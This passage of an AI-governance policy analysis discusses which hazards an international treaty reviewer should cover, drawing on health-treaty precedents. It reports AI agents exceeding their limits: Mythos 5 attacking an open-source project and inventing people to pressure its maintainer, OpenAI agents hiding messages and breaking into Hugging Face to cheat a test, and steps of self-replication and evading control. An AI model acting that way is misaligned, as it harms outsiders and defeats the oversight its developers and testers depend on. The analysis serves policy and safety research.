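A treaty could require states to convene over any model that can break two of five named programs without help. A reviewer could test this before release, and Astra would probably have crossed the threshold by the end of August. But the rule would miss weaker models that do great harm with known flaws. The WannaCry attack, for example, used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, but the victims had not installed the update. The rule could also have missed whichever models helped to find the PHP flaws, because researchers ran those audits and the threshold counts only what a model does without help. And once every frontier model can break the five programs, the reviewer can no longer use the rule to decide which ones deserve attention.

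The treaty could instead cover only attacks that do a stated amount of damage to infrastructure. Defenders could then work freely, and governments would find the treaty easier to sign because they could keep spying, which usually involves copying files without breaking anything. But damage happens after a model's release, when the reviewer can no longer prevent it and can't withdraw the model if its weights are open. The PHP flaws did so little harm in their first days that the reviewer would never have examined them. Investigators may also be unable to tell which model an attacker used, if any.

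OpenAI's system card selects attacks by the damage they would do, then judges whether the model's abilities make them more likely. It describes three catastrophes: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions. For each, OpenAI assessed whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. A treaty could use an ability test to decide which models the reviewer examines. It could then let the reviewer object only if the version on sale would substantially help with one of the listed catastrophes, or might cause one by itself.

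That last condition would have been the hardest to judge for Astra. OpenAI set traps to see whether the model would attack computers outside its task, and it never did. The British institute ran a different simulation, in which it did not tell Astra whether the internet was off limits. Astra attacked external software projects in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked them in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, and the institute could not tell how much this had affected its behaviour.

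## Autonomous replication and loss of human control

When Astra attacked software projects outside its task, no criminal was giving it orders. Most hazard lists file such behaviour under loss of control, a heading that can cover three different hazards:

- **Replication:** a model can copy itself to other computers and keep running there.
- **Acting outside instructions:** a model tends to do things that nobody asked for or that somebody has forbidden.
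- **Automated AI research:** models do so much of the work on their successors that people can no longer follow it.

Each of these hazards can occur without the others. A model may be able to replicate but never try unless a person, possibly a criminal, tells it to. Another may constantly overstep its instructions but lack the skill to do damage. A laboratory could also hand its research to perfectly obedient models and still lose track of what they were building. Each hazard needs a different test, so a reviewer whose mandate lists only "loss of control" won't know what to test for.

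| List | Replication | Acting outside instructions | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministers | Named | Named, as evading oversight | Only as a system that adapts itself |
| Beijing scientists | Red line | Red lines on deception and power seeking | Red line on self-improvement without human approval and assistance |
| Anthropic | No longer a threshold | Threshold for sabotage | Threshold |
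| OpenAI's voluntary framework | Studied, without a threshold | No threshold of its own | Two thresholds |
| EU Code of Practice, compulsory risks | Not separate | Covered by loss of control | Not separate |
| California and New York | Not named | Evading the control of the developer or user | Not named |
| UK AISI | Tests a simplified version | Tests | Tests a simplified version |

The American laws name only an outcome, a model's escape from control, and no ability that testers could measure beforehand.

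### Testing replication in steps

In 2023 researchers at the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, grouped three abilities under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation". Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, meant by this that an agent could acquire resources, create copies of itself and adapt to new challenges. UK AISI's *RepliBench*, from 2025, split replication itself into four steps:

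- obtaining money or computing power, for example by opening an account with a cloud provider
- obtaining the model's weights, for example by taking the file from a protected server
- starting a working copy on another computer, which can then do the same again
- persisting, which means keeping access to the new computer and staying out of human control

The test has 86 tasks in 20 families. The institute ran them in a sandbox and simulated outside services, such as payment processors, where it could. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. By that measure, the best model scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, or in 9 on their hardest variants. Models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency but failed completely at a simple identity check of the kind banks use. They also struggled to set up copies that would last. *RepliBench* concluded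 that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. UK AISI found that five leading models still did well at the early steps and badly at the later ones in the third quarter of 2025.

If a model fails any step necessary for replication, that is good evidence that it can't replicate. Passing each step in a separate test is much weaker evidence that it can, because in a real attempt it must complete all the steps in a row while defenders try to stop it.

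*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) describes an experiment in which models had to both break into test machines and set up a copy there. Among Anthropic's models, the success rate rose within a year from 6% for Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's, it rose from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. A much smaller Chinese model, Qwen3.6-27B, spread through a chain of four machines on three continents after a single instruction, with no further human help.

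Such rates matter because copies can make more copies. If each copy makes k attempts before somebody removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of copies grows when

k × p > 1

If 6% of attempts succeed, a copy needs 17 attempts to produce more than one new copy on average. At 33% it needs four, and at 81% it needs two. Success rates in the real world would be lower, because each of the researchers' machines had a flaw for the model to exploit. Persistence deserves its own test, because a copy that defenders delete within minutes makes few attempts, however skilled it is.

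*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, still rated the evidence on replication as speculative and conflicting. It weighed two studies from 2025, counting RepliBench as weak evidence against the ability to replicate and an experiment by Pan and colleagues as weak evidence for it. It did not weigh the May experiment, which makes a strong case that models can now copy themselves onto poorly protected machines. But that experiment does not remove the reviewers' main reservation, which was that neither 2025 study showed a model replicating for long without human help while also finding resources and avoiding detection.

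To replicate, a closed model would first have to steal its own weights from its developer, a step open-weight models can skip. A reviewer should therefore test closed models against the developer's actual security.

### Mythos 5 and an open-source project

In July 2026 UK AISI challenged seven models to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It ran this cyber challenge 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off, as was then usual. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions and Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17, in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

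In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

The institute stopped the runs within about an hour of its first alert, though the activity had begun three days earlier. In October, UK AISI (2026) wrote that the incident had caused no real-world harm. But its August report had warned that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on vigilant people rather than a technical barrier.

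A British government body was running an American company's model, which acted through GitHub, an American platform. The incident therefore crossed a border whatever the maintainer's nationality, which the institute's announcement doesn't give. A mandate that required actual harm in another state still wouldn't cover it.

Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the maintainer was part of the simulation, which could excuse its attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident offline, with facts added to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. After 16, it still attacked in every run. When the notes also contained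 an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers call this motivated reasoning, because every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In some of the original runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 sometimes overstepped even when it had the instructions it needed.

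Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in at most 1% of runs.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face that month ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to May, when agents in training began leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. One team noticed this in late May. The leaders who handled a related fault in early July did not understand why the messages mattered, and the company restarted its cyber tests.

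The agents were trying to cheat on one of those tests. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Agents that were stuck went looking for solutions on other companies' systems. The break-in did not improve their scores. Most of these agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they had read a description of the test online and concluded that the marking was stricter than it was.

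Some agents declined to take part. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, then carried on after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials for the company's internal messaging and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI reports that its own customers' data was unaffected. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before one of OpenAI's alarms led it to discover what its agents had been doing. OpenAI (2026) says that the security company CrowdStrike checked its account of the agents' actions, and that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, assessed the models' behaviour.

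It is less clear whether this incident crossed a border. The developer and the victim are both American companies. The agents took credentials from servers in four regions, but OpenAI did not name the countries. If a treaty counted only harm outside the developer's country, the Hugging Face break-in might not qualify, while the far less damaging breach of Australia's Medicare portal a month earlier would. This is a reason to also count incidents in which the same agents could as easily have attacked a foreign company.

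### Models that a company uses only in-house

A reviewer that examined models only before release would never have seen the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. Testing a similar model as a finished product would probably have falsely reassured the reviewer. OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure during this test could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. The company had applied neither those protections nor its system for monitoring the agents' reasoning to its internal tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version of that monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

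UK AISI similarly concluded from its own incident that harm can come from capable agents in research settings, not only from people who misuse public products. Automated AI research makes this risk more serious because the models work on the code and training of their successors, and that work is finished before a check at release takes place.

Anthropic and OpenAI both define their highest research thresholds partly by pace, Anthropic's as a doubling and OpenAI's as a fivefold increase. Measuring either means estimating how fast the laboratory would have gone without the models. One way to start is a formula from computer engineering known as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share f of the research work s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by

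1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If writing code takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times as fast, research as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace, because everything else, such as waiting for experiments to finish, would take as long as before. For research to go five times as fast, AI would have to speed up more than 80% of the work.

Anthropic's threshold is harder to reach than a doubling suggests. The company's example requires an 81-fold gain. If the supply of chips still grows only threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of progress in one. AI would then have to accelerate more than two-thirds of the research. The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, so it could be wrong if models needed fewer experiments.

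Outside tests can measure only part of this. UK AISI found that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. Such scores help estimate s, but f depends on how a particular laboratory works, and a reviewer can learn it only from that laboratory's own records.

A reviewer may do better to measure oversight directly. If models make 1,000 changes a day to a laboratory's training code and people or independent monitors check 200 of them, 80% take effect unchecked. Calculating that figure doesn't require estimating how the laboratory would perform without AI, and it is closer to what governments fear than the pace of progress is. It would also identify a laboratory that was progressing slowly but had stopped checking changes. Companies could lower the figure with careless checks, so the reviewer would need to plant some faulty changes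 and see how many the checkers found.

Some evidence about in-house use is reassuring. In April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed cases (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). The July incidents involved later models working on much harder tasks.

The treaty would cover such use only if a duty applied when a company first uses a model for its own research, rather than when it sells the model. Companies would resist sending details of that research abroad, so the national regulator could inspect the records and pass on only a few figures, such as the share of unchecked changes, and any incident in which an agent reached an outside system.

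### Evidence of escape, but not of catastrophe

An international reviewer should judge the risk of losing control of a replicating model because its copies might run in a dozen countries, and no government could remove them all by itself. Police also can't deter or arrest anyone when no human is behind an attack. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, so the problem won't be limited to a few American companies that publish reports on their mistakes.

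However, nobody has died in these incidents, and no published case shows a model surviving on the internet against its developer's wishes. In four other cases, Claude models reached real systems after an outside partner mistakenly connected them to the internet while telling them they were in a simulation. Anthropic then searched its records, reviewed 9.2 million transcripts more closely and found nothing else as serious. Human error therefore accounts for some of the recorded incidents, and UK AISI also admits to human error in its own test.

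Some people even suspect that companies exaggerate the danger as marketing. According to Stanciuc, Bengio acknowledged this suspicion before the Security Council and replied that independent experts had validated the reports. The British case is better evidence than his assurance, because UK AISI has no model to sell and had to admit that its own test had targeted members of the public.

The success rate in a replication test can rise from 6% to 81% within a year, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety. But the two incidents don't show that a catastrophe is close. In both, the agents were trying to get answers to a test, not to survive, and people noticed and shut them down. This evidence justifies requiring tests and incident reports, but not blocking a model merely because it might one day escape. Washington fears a reviewer with that kind of open-ended power.

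### Can a reviewer measure a tendency?

The other objection is that a reviewer can test a model's abilities but not its tendencies. UK AISI calls finding out whether models will actually misbehave "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what they can do. Astra's rate of attacking outsiders varied between tests, and no single rate is its "true" tendency. It attacked them in 32% of runs in the 100 scenarios. In the institute's other simulation, it did so in only 12% or 0.4% of runs, depending on its instructions.

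Test results are also harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's later models mentioned this much more often and attacked much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models behave better or are better at spotting the test. Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently when it took them to be real.

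A low rate is not necessarily reassuring either. Mythos 5.1 attacked in 0.3% of runs. If it did the same in real work, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one attack in 1,000 similar tasks would be

1 − 0.997^1000 ≈ 95%

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it may be in a simulation. A reviewer could adopt this rule and hold a model's attacks against it without treating good behaviour as proof of safety. The reviewer should also watch what models do and give little weight to what they say they would do, because Mythos 5 called an attack harmful and then carried it out.

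The treaty could then set a threshold for replication, because testers can control the number of machines, their defences and the instruction the model receives. For example, states might have to meet about any model that copies itself through three machines with current security updates after a single request. A model's tendency to misbehave is better handled by conditions on how a company runs its agents. A developer whose model attacked outsiders in an agreed set of scenarios would have to cut its agents off from the open internet and monitor them. Inspectors can check both precautions without knowing how often the model would misbehave.

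## Hazards the usual lists miss: the cryptography findings of December 2026 and others

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). This hazard involved no attacker and no misbehaving agent, and there is no report that anyone has exploited the weaknesses. They still concern every country that uses the internet, and most hazard lists have no category for them.

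### A weakness that is not yet an attack

Banks, websites and armies use cryptography to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. The protection rests on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. Anyone can multiply two huge prime numbers, for example, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. A weakness is a method that needs fewer steps than experts thought necessary, and it may still be useless to an attacker. Suppose experts believed that breaking a key took 2^128 steps, and a model finds a method that takes 2^100. The new method is faster by a factor of

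2^128 / 2^100 = 2^28 ≈ 268 million

But a machine performing a billion billion steps per second would still need about 40,000 years. A reviewer who measured uplift as a ratio would record an enormous uplift, although no attacker could yet use it.

The December findings lie between such a curiosity and a working attack. The companies wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and told people in a post to assume that the problem concerns anything using RSA or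 elliptic curves, the two most common families of public-key cryptography (quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai, 2026).

The weaknesses are in the mathematics and "have always existed", as the joint statement puts it, so nobody can patch them the way PHP's maintainers patched their code. Organisations have to replace the algorithms, which takes years. Meanwhile, spies can store encrypted messages and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule of thumb for this, by which data is at risk if

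x + y > z

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to replace the algorithm, and z is the number of years until an attack works. Britain wants its highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030, about four years from now. Medical records that should stay private for 20 years are therefore safe only if a working attack is more than 24 years away. Officials can consistently urge haste and deny that there is an immediate threat.

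### Who knew, and when

According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the US government since the summer that their models were progressing faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. They told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The NSA asked them to pause the research. According to a Reuters report in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), all three paused it, and Anthropic's work has been on hold since October and Google's since November. VandeHei, writing a day earlier, said it was unclear whether every company had complied.

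The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a statement with two other agencies, it also said that the disclosures posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) adds that Britain had heard of it from the United States through classified channels. EU countries worried that Washington was not giving them full information, according to Zerkalo.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), which cites Politico. A close intelligence ally and an American internet company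 seem to have known more than European governments whose banks use the same algorithms.

The confusion itself did harm. On 30 November Anthropic had published an unrelated, theoretical attack on the mathematics behind some of the new standards, and even specialists struggled to tell how serious the various warnings were. Bitcoin plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an American official saying that people didn't have to hoard food. A body that could have told all governments the same facts on the same day would have been useful that week, even if it had no power over models.

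The NSA is considering stricter rules, including security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and a first look for the agency at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. Sam Altman thinks the government is right to decide who sees such work. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and foreign companies would do the research anyway.

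A pause makes sense if the main danger is that China steals the results, which some American intelligence officials fear. It makes much less sense if others can find the weaknesses themselves, and two companies found them separately, which suggests that a third could. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind.

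Giving a code-breaking agency the first look is also a problem because the agency may keep what it finds for its own use. The NSA went public this time, but it had earlier kept the exploit that was later used in WannaCry. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without explaining why, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". If so, Washington already holds one of the two keys that dual-key approval requires, but other governments can't see which hazards it is guarding against.

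### The case against seven sets of wording

| List | Relevant wording | Would it cover the findings? |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministers | Help for "non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons; evading oversight | No |
| Beijing scientists | Autonomous cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | No, because nobody attacked anything |
| OpenAI, High | Automating the "discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Only once someone can exploit the weakness |
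| OpenAI, Critical | Working exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" | No |
| Anthropic | No threshold for cyberattacks | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Cyber offence, including through "automated vulnerability discovery" | Probably |
| California and New York | A cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight" | No, since there was no attack and researchers were in charge |

The EU's wording works best because it treats finding a flaw as itself dangerous. But the Code covers models that companies put on the European market, and the models in this case were unreleased. A company that complied would also report to the EU's AI Office, where Kenya and Brazil are not represented.

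OpenAI's thresholds have a subtler gap. The models involved may well have already reached High or Critical because of their other cyber skills, as Astra had. A reviewer might have examined the right model but spent weeks checking whether it could break into a browser. Defining the target by how many people depend on it would not have closed the gap if the clause still required an attack.

A treaty could cover this case with a separate duty to report. The duty might apply to any discovery, made with substantial help from a frontier model, that weakens a protection people in many countries depend on, even if no one can exploit it yet. It should not extend to the method, because telling 190 governments how to break a code would enable some of them to do it. Members need to know that a weakness exists, what to replace and how quickly. The NSA's public advice came close to this but did not identify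 the weakened algorithms.

Biologists have already tried something similar. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, showed that AI-redesigned toxins could get past the software that DNA sellers use to spot dangerous orders. They were right to work with the software's makers on a repair before publishing, although software is much easier to replace than the world's cryptography. An outside body now controls who may see the sensitive data.

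A reviewer could check a report of a working attack without learning the method. For a signature scheme, the reviewer creates a new key, gives the developer the public half, and sees whether the developer can forge a signature with it. An attack that only saves some steps is harder to confirm, so the most urgent findings would be the easiest to check. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, compares the difficulty of verifying two earlier findings, which Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had published openly because they affected no system in use. Anyone could run the attack on a weakened version of HAWK, a new signature scheme, within hours. The improved attack on a reduced version of AES, a very common cipher, was much harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps there, but an expert still has to confirm that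 it proves the right theorem.

### Manipulation and concentration of power

Most drafters of risk lists probably never thought of cryptography. Four other hazards are missing from many lists because governments disagree about them, or because nobody knows what a reviewer would do about them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers a way to sort them. It covers six risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental harm and geopolitical harm. It compares them by seven features, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether a person or an AI system causes it, how far it reaches, and whether it is direct or indirect. Severity alone isn't enough to put a hazard in a reviewer's mandate. Tests of a single model work best when the harm follows directly from something the model does, and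 the four hazards differ a good deal in this respect.

Among the hazards the usual lists miss, large-scale manipulation is the strongest candidate for international review. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated campaign on TikTok, which Romanian officials linked to Russia. It is unclear how much AI contributed. But a model could run such a campaign from abroad in any language, and the regulator in its home country has little reason to protect foreign elections. Persuasion can also be measured. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did so in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by having 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people.

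Their results are also an argument against including persuasion. Specialised training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions up to 27%, and both mattered more than a model's size. A reviewer that examined only frontier models would therefore miss a small model trained for propaganda. Governments that censor their press would also welcome an international rule against "distortion", the EU's word, and would apply it to their critics. It would be safer for the reviewer to publish measurements of persuasion than to block models for being persuasive.

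Concentration of power, which Bengio raised at the Security Council, is almost the reverse case, because the hazard may be graver but the test for it is worse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI systems that replace these people also remove their chance to refuse. A national regulator is poorly placed to object if its own government is gaining the power. The NSA's proposed first look is a mild example, since it would give one state early access to results that might make other countries' messages readable.

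But a reviewer would have to decide when a lead in AI becomes excessive, and the United States, which leads now, would assume that the clause was aimed at it. Many governments would call a domestic power grab an internal matter. A reviewer that could stop any model on this ground would also have a worrying amount of power itself. A narrower question, which a reviewer could test, is whether somebody has trained a model to serve them secretly while it works for others. Davidson and colleagues call this a secret loyalty. Drafters could list secret loyalties alongside sabotage and leave the rest of the problem to politics.

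### Military AI and slow harms

Military AI is built for use across borders, and its failures could kill people in countries that had no say in building it. A false alarm from a system that watches for missile launches, for example, could start a war. Yet the Seoul ministers mostly limited themselves to commercial and public models, and the EU's AI Act exempts military uses. The reason is secrecy, since a test that reveals how a weapon fails would help an enemy, and no nuclear power will hand its command software to a committee that includes its rivals.

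States have had more success with promises about conduct. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to open its laboratories to inspectors, though neither can verify that the other has complied. Armed forces buy commercial models, so a reviewer that tested the civilian version would learn something about the military one. That is a reason not to exempt a commercial model merely because an army uses it, but it doesn't justify giving the reviewer a mandate over weapons.

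An international reviewer is least suited to judging harms that build up slowly across many models. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent. As AI replaces human work, that need weakens, and people could lose influence over their economies and governments without any AI system rebelling. The case for international action is strong because a country that held back from replacing human work with AI would fall behind countries that didn't.

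But as with mass unemployment, no particular model is at fault. Suppose 20 models each make 4% of a country's lending decisions. Together they make 80%, but each is far below any limit a reviewer might set, and if the reviewer removed one, the other 19 would take over its share. Somebody should track the total, and the UN's scientific panel on AI is better suited to that than a body that mainly decides whether to object to a model. Chin's distinction between gradual and sudden loss of control is useful here, because a treaty that said only "loss of control" could be read as assigning both to the reviewer.

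### Models that nobody can recall

After the December findings, Anthropic and OpenAI began strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. Nobody can strengthen the safeguards in copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. If states added cryptography to the reviewer's mandate in 2028, the open-weight models downloaded in 2027 would stay in use, whatever they could do.

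Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six. In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October, near the top of the range that UK AISI had measured in July. On these estimates, if a closed model able to find the December weaknesses went on sale in January 2027, a comparable model that anyone could download would follow between April and August. American government agencies, however, have until 2035 to finish replacing their cryptography.

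A treaty could give the reviewer time to act before publication by requiring a waiting period, during which the company offers the model only through its own servers while others test it and defenders make repairs. Moonshot did this on a small scale with Kimi K3 in July, when it planned to publish the weights 11 days after release. A few months would be more useful. States could also have the reviewer check open-weight models for a wider range of hazards than closed ones, since it can't revisit them once the weights are public.

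People who depend on open-weight models have good reasons to object. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to defend itself when American products were too restricted to help. By the time an open-weight model becomes dangerous, a closed model has usually had the same capabilities for months, and its safeguards may have let some misuse through, so the added danger is smaller than it looks. The burden would also fall mainly on Chinese companies, which make the best open-weight models, and Beijing might see the rule as another "technological blockade". A waiting period addresses some of these objections because it is temporary, but it wouldn't restrain developers in states outside the treaty.

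### How short should the list be?

Every added hazard gives some government a new reason to refuse. As a rough illustration, suppose a reluctant government has a 90% chance of finding any given hazard acceptable, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts a whole list of four is

0.9^4 ≈ 66%

and for a list of eight it drops to 43%. A short list also suits the reviewer, which will have few biologists and few people who can judge a browser exploit, and it would answer part of Washington's complaint about a "drift toward global governance".

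The arithmetic leaves out bargaining. Governments accept clauses they dislike in return for ones they want, and a list confined to American and Chinese fears offers little to Kenya, or even to China, which has its own complaints about export controls. The cryptography findings are a stronger objection. A list covering biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would have satisfied most experts in November 2026, but it would not have required anyone to tell a foreign government about the cryptographic weaknesses.

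Both sides have a point, because they have different powers in mind. A list that lets a reviewer object to a model should be short, since each entry can deprive a company of its product and a government of its advantage. A list of things that states must report can be longer, though reporting can still require them to give up secrets. The US government withheld details in December even from European allies, and it is very unlikely to accept a duty to share a method of breaking codes. It might accept a duty to tell every member which algorithms to replace and by when, though in December even that would have required it to name the algorithms.

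## Older treaties as models for a clause: diseases, chemicals and transboundary accidents

Governments have already had to define the scope of treaties on epidemics, poison gas, chemical plants near borders and plutonium. Several of these agreements use both a hazard list and a general test, and attach different duties to each.

### From three diseases to four questions

The International Health Regulations require members of the World Health Organization (WHO) to report outbreaks that could spread abroad. Until 2005 this duty covered only listed diseases. After smallpox was eradicated, the list contained only cholera, plague and yellow fever, as Baker and Fidler (2006) recount in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*. It therefore didn't cover SARS, a new disease, when it appeared. WHO could also act only on information from governments, which often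 failed to report outbreaks because they feared losing trade and tourists.

The 2005 revision replaced the list with a procedure, in Annex 2 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*. National officials who learn of a worrying event answer four questions:

1. Is its impact on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
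4. Is there a significant risk that it will lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO. Officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and 24 more to report it. The cause doesn't matter, so a chemical leak or a deliberate release also counts.

Some diseases are still listed by name, and a country must report even one case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza without going through the questions. For cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever and haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, officials must always go through the questions but may conclude that no report is needed. The same applies to any other event of potential international concern, including those of unknown cause. According to WHO's *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025), amendments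 that took effect in September 2025 single out clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause, which is how COVID-19 first appeared.

After a country notifies WHO of an event, the director-general decides separately whether it is an emergency, meaning that it is extraordinary, endangers other countries and may need a coordinated response. The four questions are a low-effort filter before this more consequential judgment.

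### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

On 5 May 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Four health workers had died within four days. Those facts seem enough to answer yes to the first two questions, before anyone knew what the disease was. A list of named diseases would have been much less useful, because the standard Ebola test came back negative on all 20 initial samples. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative that this test can miss. WHO (2026) reports that the national laboratory identified the virus on 15 May and that Uganda confirmed an imported case the same day.

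The director-general declared an emergency on 17 May, citing the spread to Uganda and the lack of an approved vaccine or treatment (WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the full reasons). WHO was still pursuing the two governments for official notifications, but it could act without them because the 2005 revision lets it use other sources. This was the first time a director-general had declared an emergency before convening WHO's committee of outside experts, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026).

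The procedure worked quickly once somebody raised the alarm, but the alarm came late. The first known patient had fallen ill on 24 April. By the time of the announcement there were 246 suspected cases, about five times as many as when the West African epidemic was announced in 2014, according to Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026). Some critics also blame WHO for waiting ten days for laboratory confirmation before telling the public. By 17 November there were 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, and the emergency continued, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

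The other main criticism is that an emergency declaration binds nobody. WHO advised against travel restrictions, but within days the United States barred travellers from three African countries, and Canada suspended immigration documents for their residents. The regulations allow countries to go further than WHO advises if they have scientific grounds and inform WHO within 48 hours. Völkerrechtsblog argues that blanket bans discourage governments from reporting the next outbreak. Similarly, a government that reported a dangerous AI model would risk other countries banning all of its companies' products. An AI treaty could reduce that risk by forbidding members to restrict a developer's other models solely because one was reported.

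### The price of a cautious test

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) applied the four questions to 175 past events, using only what officials could have known at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The questions identified 44 of the 46 events that the experts judged to be of concern, but also flagged 80 of the other 129.

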